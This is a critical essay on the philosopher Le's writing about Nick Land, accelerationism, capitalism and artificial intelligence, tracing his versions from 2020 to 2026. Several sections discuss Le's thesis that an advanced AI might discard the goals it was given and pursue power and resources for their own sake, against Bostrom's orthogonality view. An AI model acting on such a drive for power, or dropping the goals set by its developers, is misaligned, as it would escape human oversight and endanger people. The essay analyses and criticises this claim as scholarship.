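Le's 2022 course on AI included DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a good example of how competition can greatly improve a program's ability without changing its goal. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. A new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games between them. Within days it was beating the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and its goal was still to win at Go. Because it only plays Go, however, it is limited evidence about general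 intelligence.

Le could make a better argument from selection than the one in his third chapter. Evolution favoured animals that ate energy-rich food, and humans ended up liking sugar even when they don't need the calories. If developers kept selecting the machines that were best at gaining resources and improving themselves, they might get machines that valued those things as ends in themselves, without having reasoned their way to those values. But this wouldn't show that every possible intelligence wants power, because the result would depend on how people had trained these particular machines, and different training could change it.

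Negarestani makes a related point against Land in the Triple Ampersand essay. He argues that selection has no single direction, because what survives depends on the environment, and people can redesign the environment. When two systems each form a large part of the other's environment, selection may favour coordination over fighting.

The third and fourth chapters are also in tension. An agent that wants power has a reason to eliminate its rivals, but it needs them if competition is what makes it stronger. Nietzsche discussed this problem in an early essay on Homer, where he suggested that the Greeks originally used ostracism to remove anyone so dominant that the contest would stop. An AGI might avoid the problem by competing with copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, provided that it could trust the copies to accept defeat.

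### Versions from 2020 to 2025

The Slovenian journal Šum published *What AI Wants* in February 2020. The author note describes Le as a doctoral candidate at Monash, so the doctorate was probably under way by then. Deakin's repository classes the essay as non-refereed, and it reads that way. Bostrom is the only AI theorist Le criticises, and the argument relies on psychoanalysis as much as on Nietzsche. Le takes from Lou Salomé and Sabina Spielrein, two early psychoanalysts, the idea that creating something new requires destroying what was there before, as when two cells fuse and cease to exist separately. Le then compares the drives that protect an AI's existing goal to the ego, and its creative drives to Freud's death drive. Le ends by suggesting that people's fears about AI are memories of a future extinction, and illustrates this with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*. The essay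 is fun to read, but its analogies with cells and lovers are poor evidence about software.

By the second half of 2022, Le was criticising Negarestani as well as Bostrom. The outline of MSCP's twelve-lecture course *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* already contains the thesis's diagnosis of the split between facts and values. Le also now describes Nietzsche's argument as a transcendental deduction, Kant's term for showing that something must be true for experience, or in this case willing, to be possible. The course still covers psychoanalysis, and it has two lectures on capitalism as an existing superintelligence and others on spaceflight and ocean cities.

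Le's summer 2024 course keeps to Bostrom and Nietzsche, and his thesis a few months later adds only Negarestani. Both are much better for this narrower focus. Le's conclusion is also more cautious in the thesis, where he writes that an advanced AI "might" put power first. In 2020 he wrote that it "would surely" do so.

On 18 March 2025 Le presented the argument to a research group at Deakin. The abstract in *Artificial Will* (Le, 2025) adds the slogan "the autonomization of ends might lead to the end of autonomy", meaning that a machine free enough to drop its assigned goals would end up serving drives it never chose. Le had used the slogan before, with "will" instead of "might", in an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

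A chapter also called "Artificial Will" appeared that September in Urbanomic's *Machine Decision is Not Final* (2025), a collection about China and AI to which Negarestani also contributed. The chapter makes the same argument, but with little of the thesis's caution. Le calls the acquisition of means "the true transcendental end of intelligence" and says it is hardwired into all intelligent systems.

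In the thesis summary, Le calls the danger an "overlooked possibility", but Land had already considered it. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land starts, as Le does, from the basic AI drives described by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and uses them to argue against orthogonality. Le had himself reported in 2019 that Land rejected orthogonality. Le adds a detailed comparison with Bostrom and Negarestani, and a source in Nietzsche for an argument that Land's readers already knew.

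### Giving AI human goals

Le and Bostrom agree that an AGI could be very dangerous whatever its goal. Bostrom notes that humans might threaten a sand-counting machine's plans, and that human bodies are made of matter it could use. The two disagree about whether a better goal would help. In Bostrom's view, a machine that started with good goals would have a reason to protect them, so the hard part is giving it those goals. If Le is right, that isn't enough, because the machine might later discard them. Negarestani's hope of a machine that shares in human reasoning would then fail too, since the machine could also discard the community's norms.

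Le concludes that rationalist theories "may be overestimating humanity's capacity to steer" AGI. The arguments in the thesis support this cautious claim, but not a much stronger one. They give developers a reason to check whether a machine has come to want resources or intelligence for their own sake, which could plausibly happen through selection during training.

If the stronger claim in the Urbanomic chapter is right, every intelligent system has a built-in drive for power that overrides whatever else it wants. Research on giving AGI human values would then be close to pointless, and the remaining options would be to limit what AGI can do or not to build it. Le told the Future of Life Institute that AI safety research could do a great deal for human prosperity, which is easier to believe if only the weaker version is true.

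## The book on Land and the public writing of 2025 and 2026

*Unknown Lands: Decoding Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy* came out after Le's doctorate, but Le wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, before the press took much interest in Land. Hurst remarks that Le "publishes at a delay". The book is dated 2025, and its Melbourne launch followed in March 2026. It is short, at 258 small pages according to its distributor, Books at Manic. Le is a founding editor of the publisher, Index Press, according to the New Centre's biography, so Le didn't have to persuade an outside publisher to print it.

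The book on Land may not be the first book Le planned to publish. In April 2025 a workshop notice in Farrago, a Melbourne student magazine, announced that Le's first book, *The Future in the Making*, was coming soon. This seems more likely to have been a separate project than a working title for the book on Land, since Le taught a course called The Future in the Making that semester and had been using the title *Unknown Lands* since 2019.

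Marc Andreessen ordered a copy of the book, and about a hundred people came to its launch at a gallery behind a Baptist church in Brunswick. Hurst found that most of the conversations there were about AI, especially who was using ChatGPT to write what. Interest in AI is probably the best explanation for why people were reading a 2018 manuscript in 2026.

Hurst calls the book the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas. This may well be true of published books, but Stephen Overy wrote a doctoral thesis on Land at Newcastle University in the mid-2010s. Overy called Land's philosophy "anti-anthropocentric" in its title, so Le was also not the first to centre a reading of Land on his attack on anthropocentrism. Le makes the bolder claim that this attack explains all of Land's changes of position.

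### One motive for every change of mind

Le taught this argument at the MSCP in 2019 and repeated it almost word for word in a twelve-week version five years later. The argument starts from death, which Land uses to test other philosophers, as in Le's 2018 article on Brassier.

According to the MSCP's 2019 outline, Land thought Kant's philosophy reflected the way capitalist empires depend on workers abroad while keeping them at a distance. He accused Heidegger of taming Trakl's poems by reading their images of animals, madness and death as symbols of spirit. He contrasted both philosophers with Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Bataille, who in his view had discovered a savage and impersonal world beyond rational knowledge. Up to 1992 Land expected a revolt against capitalism to break the human order. From 1993 he thought capitalism was already breaking it and would finish doing so by building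 a superintelligence.

The reading explains how both the left and the right can find something to use in Land, which Le (2024) treats as one of the main questions about him in *Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy*. It also makes the change of 1993 look less like a conversion.

But death marks the point where thinking stops, whereas a superintelligence would think better than any human. Its arrival would show that human intelligence is not the highest kind, which is compatible with thought going on forever. Le describes the later Land as expecting technology to give ever greater insight into what lies beyond human reason, but he doesn't draw the consequence. If the early Land wanted to show that thought has a limit and the later Land wanted something to get past that limit, then Land's aim changed along with his means.

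The thesis is also a little too easy to satisfy, because almost anything that disrupts human life could count as a means of humbling humanity. It would help to know which political turns the thesis rules out. Neoreaction is the obvious test, but Le's two courses stop at the end of the 1990s. Hurst describes Land's account on X today as full of immigration and race-focused crime statistics and antisemitic theories. Someone who wanted only to confront humanity with its own extinction would have no particular reason to post these. Le argued in 2018 that Land's alliance with neoreaction is tactical, which might explain his support for the corporate state but hardly explains these posts.

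Land would probably dislike the question of motive. He told Le in a recent interview that the "biographical stance" is a delusion to escape. In the book, Le calls Land a "sociocultural symptom" rather than a person, which is hard to reconcile with the book's focus on a motive, because symptoms don't have motives.

### The Aeon essay

On 11 June 2026, Le put the argument to a much larger audience in *The no-human future*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon. He starts from the claim that the public now knows two kinds of accelerationist, who want opposite things, and that "both have it wrong".

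Violent accelerationism came to wide attention in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. In a section of his manifesto on accelerationism, he recommended destabilising society because he believed comfort prevents revolutionary change. In August 2024 the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, named accelerationists among the threats behind a higher terrorism alert. He described them as white supremacists who want the present order to collapse so that the one they see as rightful can return.

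Le thinks these people borrow half of Land's idea. They agree that pushing the modern world to its breaking point will bring about something new. But in a passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes at length, Le says they then take "a step backwards" and hope for a revival of tradition. Land has no interest in preserving any human population, white or otherwise.

This is right about the goal, but "borrow" may be the wrong word. Le's own examples of the violent strategy include the Order, an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s, and the neo-Nazi who set off nail bombs in London in 1999. Both came before the word accelerationism was in use, and nothing suggests that either owed anything to Land. White supremacists seem to have had the strategy before they adopted the name. If so, Land would be less connected to the terrorists than Le implies when he calls their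 view a "vulgarisation" of Land's. That wouldn't clear Land of racism, because someone can hold racist views without wanting an ethnostate.

Effective accelerationism is a more interesting case because its supporters cite Land. Two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, coined the name. Le quotes Andreessen's claim that the "techno-capital machine" works for humanity. Land describes the machine in much the same way but expects it to replace us. Le also traces the movement's political success, from its support for Donald Trump in 2024 to the Stargate Project, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure by 2029.

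Le shows that e/acc and Land disagree about what happens to humans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Andreessen misreads Land. He could understand Land, accept his account of how competition drives technology, and reject his forecast. To show that e/acc is wrong, Le would need an argument that the machine won't go on serving people, and an accurate reading of Land can't establish that. The argument in Le's doctorate about machines dropping their assigned goals might, if it worked.

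Land has no special claim to the word "accelerationism". As Le notes, Noys coined it without mentioning Land, and Land didn't use it for his own philosophy in the 1990s. So Le can say that Land's version came before e/acc and differs from it, but not that everyone else is misusing Land's term.

### How readers took it

Le did several interviews about the book. Reletter's listing of Le's newsletter, *Architechtonics*, includes posts that mention one on the podcast Hermitix and another on the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The ABC interview is most likely the February 2026 episode of *The Philosopher's Zone*, since Le describes his 2025 ABC appearance as a discussion of neorationalism with several other philosophers. The *Pittsburgh Review of Books* published the book's introduction.

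The attention has brought Le more publicity than criticism. Hurst calls Le a "superspreader" of Land's ideas in Melbourne, a joke about how widely those ideas have spread that gives little indication of whether Le reads Land correctly. Two readers commenting under Le's notice of the Aeon essay, *The No-Human Future*, praised the essay and called it terrifying.

The oddest response is in Mind Matters, a site that defends human exceptionalism. Denyse O'Leary accepts Le's account of Land and uses it as a warning. She reasons that if humans are only elaborate machines and death ends everything, a philosophy that welcomes better machines is no great surprise, and that popular science already shares most of its assumptions. O'Leary thus draws a case for human self-importance from Le's account of an attack on it. But she moves too fast, because many people think that humans are biological machines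 and would still rather not be replaced, which is consistent with materialism.

A reader of Le's *Capitalism as Singularity* made a more useful criticism, asking why Le and Land call capitalism intelligent at all. Trial and error can produce complicated things without anyone understanding them, as evolution does, so "intelligence" may be a human idea projected onto the process. This objection is awkward for Le and Land because they both oppose anthropocentrism.

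### Capitalism as a condition of action

The book and the Aeon essay are mainly about what Land thinks. Le's own view is clearer in the 2026 conversation with Land, which Le published in instalments. In the second, Le defines capitalism by two features.

If one baker spends the profits on holidays and another buys a better oven, the second will soon sell cheaper bread and put the first out of business. Only bakers who keep putting their profits into ovens remain. Le calls this a means-ends reversal, because improving the means of production has become the purpose of production. The other feature is competitive selection. Nobody has to decide in advance which oven is best, since it will become clear from lower costs and higher profits.

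Le then claims that capitalism in this sense is transcendental, meaning that it is a condition of any goal-directed action. He considers Nietzsche's will to power an early version of the idea and Bostrom's instrumental convergence an incomplete one, because it leaves out competition and never quite turns the means into the end. Le thinks the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises gave the best version when he tried to derive economics from the bare fact that people use means to pursue ends. He calls Mises's *Human Action* perhaps the greatest work of transcendental philosophy since Kant.

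Mises is a strange ally here, because even on his account purposeful action is possible without capitalism. He knew that a castaway who weaves a net to catch fish is using means to reach an end, despite having no competitors and no prices. He also argued that socialist planners couldn't calculate rationally without market prices for capital goods, but those planners would still be acting, even if they did it badly.

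Le also admits to being torn between Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Mises insisted that markets always come down to the conscious decisions of individuals, and Le prefers Hayek's picture of a system that organises itself. But Hayek was much more open to empirical evidence than Mises. Le takes the necessity from Mises and the self-organising system from Hayek, and it isn't obvious that the two are compatible.

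Le weakens the claim further by conceding that modern industrial capitalism is only the fullest realisation of these conditions, and that other agents realise them to lesser degrees. He calls capitalism a "regulative ideal" towards which every intelligence gravitates. Kant distinguished regulative ideals from conditions of possibility. Every experience must meet the conditions of experience, but people can fall short of an ideal indefinitely. If capitalism is an ideal, agents can still act without reaching it.

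Le's definition also omits private ownership of the means of production and wage labour, which critics of capitalism usually object to. Under his definition, worker-owned cooperatives that competed and reinvested would count as fully capitalist. So even if competition were inescapable, it wouldn't follow that private ownership and wage labour are inescapable too.

### Land on containment

Land says he agrees with a huge amount of this, but objects that libertarians were also right about capitalism and governments ignored them. He thinks people are "in some sense deluded" if they believe capitalism must win because it is the only thing that makes sense.

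Land takes from Deleuze and Guattari, who were drawing on the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, the idea that human societies are devices for keeping capitalism out, and that it gets in when they fail. His example, which he admits is crude, is northern Italy, where rival city states couldn't agree on anything. A military engineer whom one city turned away could sell the same invention to its enemy, so no city could safely refuse. Land says China was far better at holding capitalism back and stopped only after a century of humiliation. He suspects that the Communist Party is always considering whether to suppress capitalism again, and that a China without rivals would do so.

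This is surprising coming from Land. If capitalism depends on rulers failing to coordinate, then rulers who did coordinate could stop it, and an enforceable agreement between the main powers to halt AI development might work. Land still holds that the outcome is settled at a level he compares to providence. But his account of history gives people who want to slow AI down a better reason for hope than most of his critics do. He adds that the arrival of large language models has made his earlier despair look a bit overstated.

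Le tries to keep both parts of the view by saying that politics controls only the speed of the process. Le has never found "accelerationism" a useful name for what capital does, but thinks it suits politics quite well, because political will amounts to speeding the process up or slowing it down.

Le then argues that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, politics is a "friendly AI" project, an attempt to make a powerful machine safe for humans. In his view, social democracy and fascism try to make the machine serve human purposes, while communism tries to shut it off. Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least strongly analogous.

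The comparison is neat, and it helps explain why Land's admirers are so hostile to AI safety. But it is a very thin account of politics, because it sorts governments only by what they do to capital, which puts a Scandinavian welfare state beside Mussolini's Italy. It also assumes that regulating capital slows it down. Western Europe's economies grew faster in the decades after 1945, under Keynesian policies and expanding welfare states, than they have since. There were other causes, including reconstruction, but the record doesn't suggest that these policies slowed growth.

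### Sovereign property

Le wonders whether Yarvin's idea of sovereign property might be another friendly AI project, alongside the other three. Land says it is the opposite.

In Yarvin's scheme, ordinary property such as a house or shares is secondary because it depends on a state recognising the owner's title, and the state can withdraw that recognition. Sovereign property does not depend on a state's recognition because its owner can defend it. Land thinks this distinction is as important as Marx's distinction between labour and labour power. He also thinks that without it, Austrian economics is naive, because the theory describes how markets would work without political interference.

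On this view somebody always holds sovereign property, whether or not anyone admits it. The Soviet Communist Party held all of it, and abolished most secondary property until the threat of starvation forced Lenin to let markets back in. In the West, sovereign property belongs informally to the "Cathedral". Land's example is the *New York Times*, which can make companies succeed or fail through its influence on politics. Yarvin's proposed tradable shares would put a number on that kind of power. Land thinks that capitalism would then operate throughout society, instead of only where a state permits it, and Le accepts the correction.

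In 2018 Le had noted the paradox that Land needs an enormous corporate state to set the market free. Sovereign property is Land's best answer, and Le doesn't press him on it in the interview, though it has weaknesses. Shares in a sovereign corporation are worth having only if the commanders of its army respect them. Otherwise the shareholders hold secondary property, by permission of the generals, and the problem Yarvin set out to solve remains. Influence is also hard to price, because much of a newspaper's power depends on readers believing that it isn't for sale.

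### For or against

Le tells Land that academics often respond to talk of accelerationism by asking "but are you for this?" Le tends to dismiss the question as irrelevant to critical philosophy in the Kantian tradition, which studies the conditions of something rather than supporting or opposing it, and Land agrees.

This has some merit. Explaining Land doesn't commit anyone to sharing his hopes, and a scholar who had to denounce every unpleasant idea would have little time left to study. If capitalism really were as unavoidable as Le thinks, it would also matter little whether anyone approved of it.

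But later in the same conversation Le says that people can collectively make the process faster or slower. They then have to decide which to do, so "are you for this?" is a reasonable question. Kant doesn't help avoid it, because Le and Land agree that *Human Action* is in effect a rewriting of Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason*, whose main subject is what people ought to do.

Land takes a side. Just before Le brings up the question, Land says that he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, and he calls communists who want to speed up capitalism his brothers, even though they expect the acceleration to end in free time for everyone. Le also took sides in his 2018 and 2019 articles, which called for an anti-capitalist politics and criticised Land's concessions to patriarchy. In 2026 Le comes closest to an answer when he writes "I still trust the plan", which could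 be a prediction or an endorsement.
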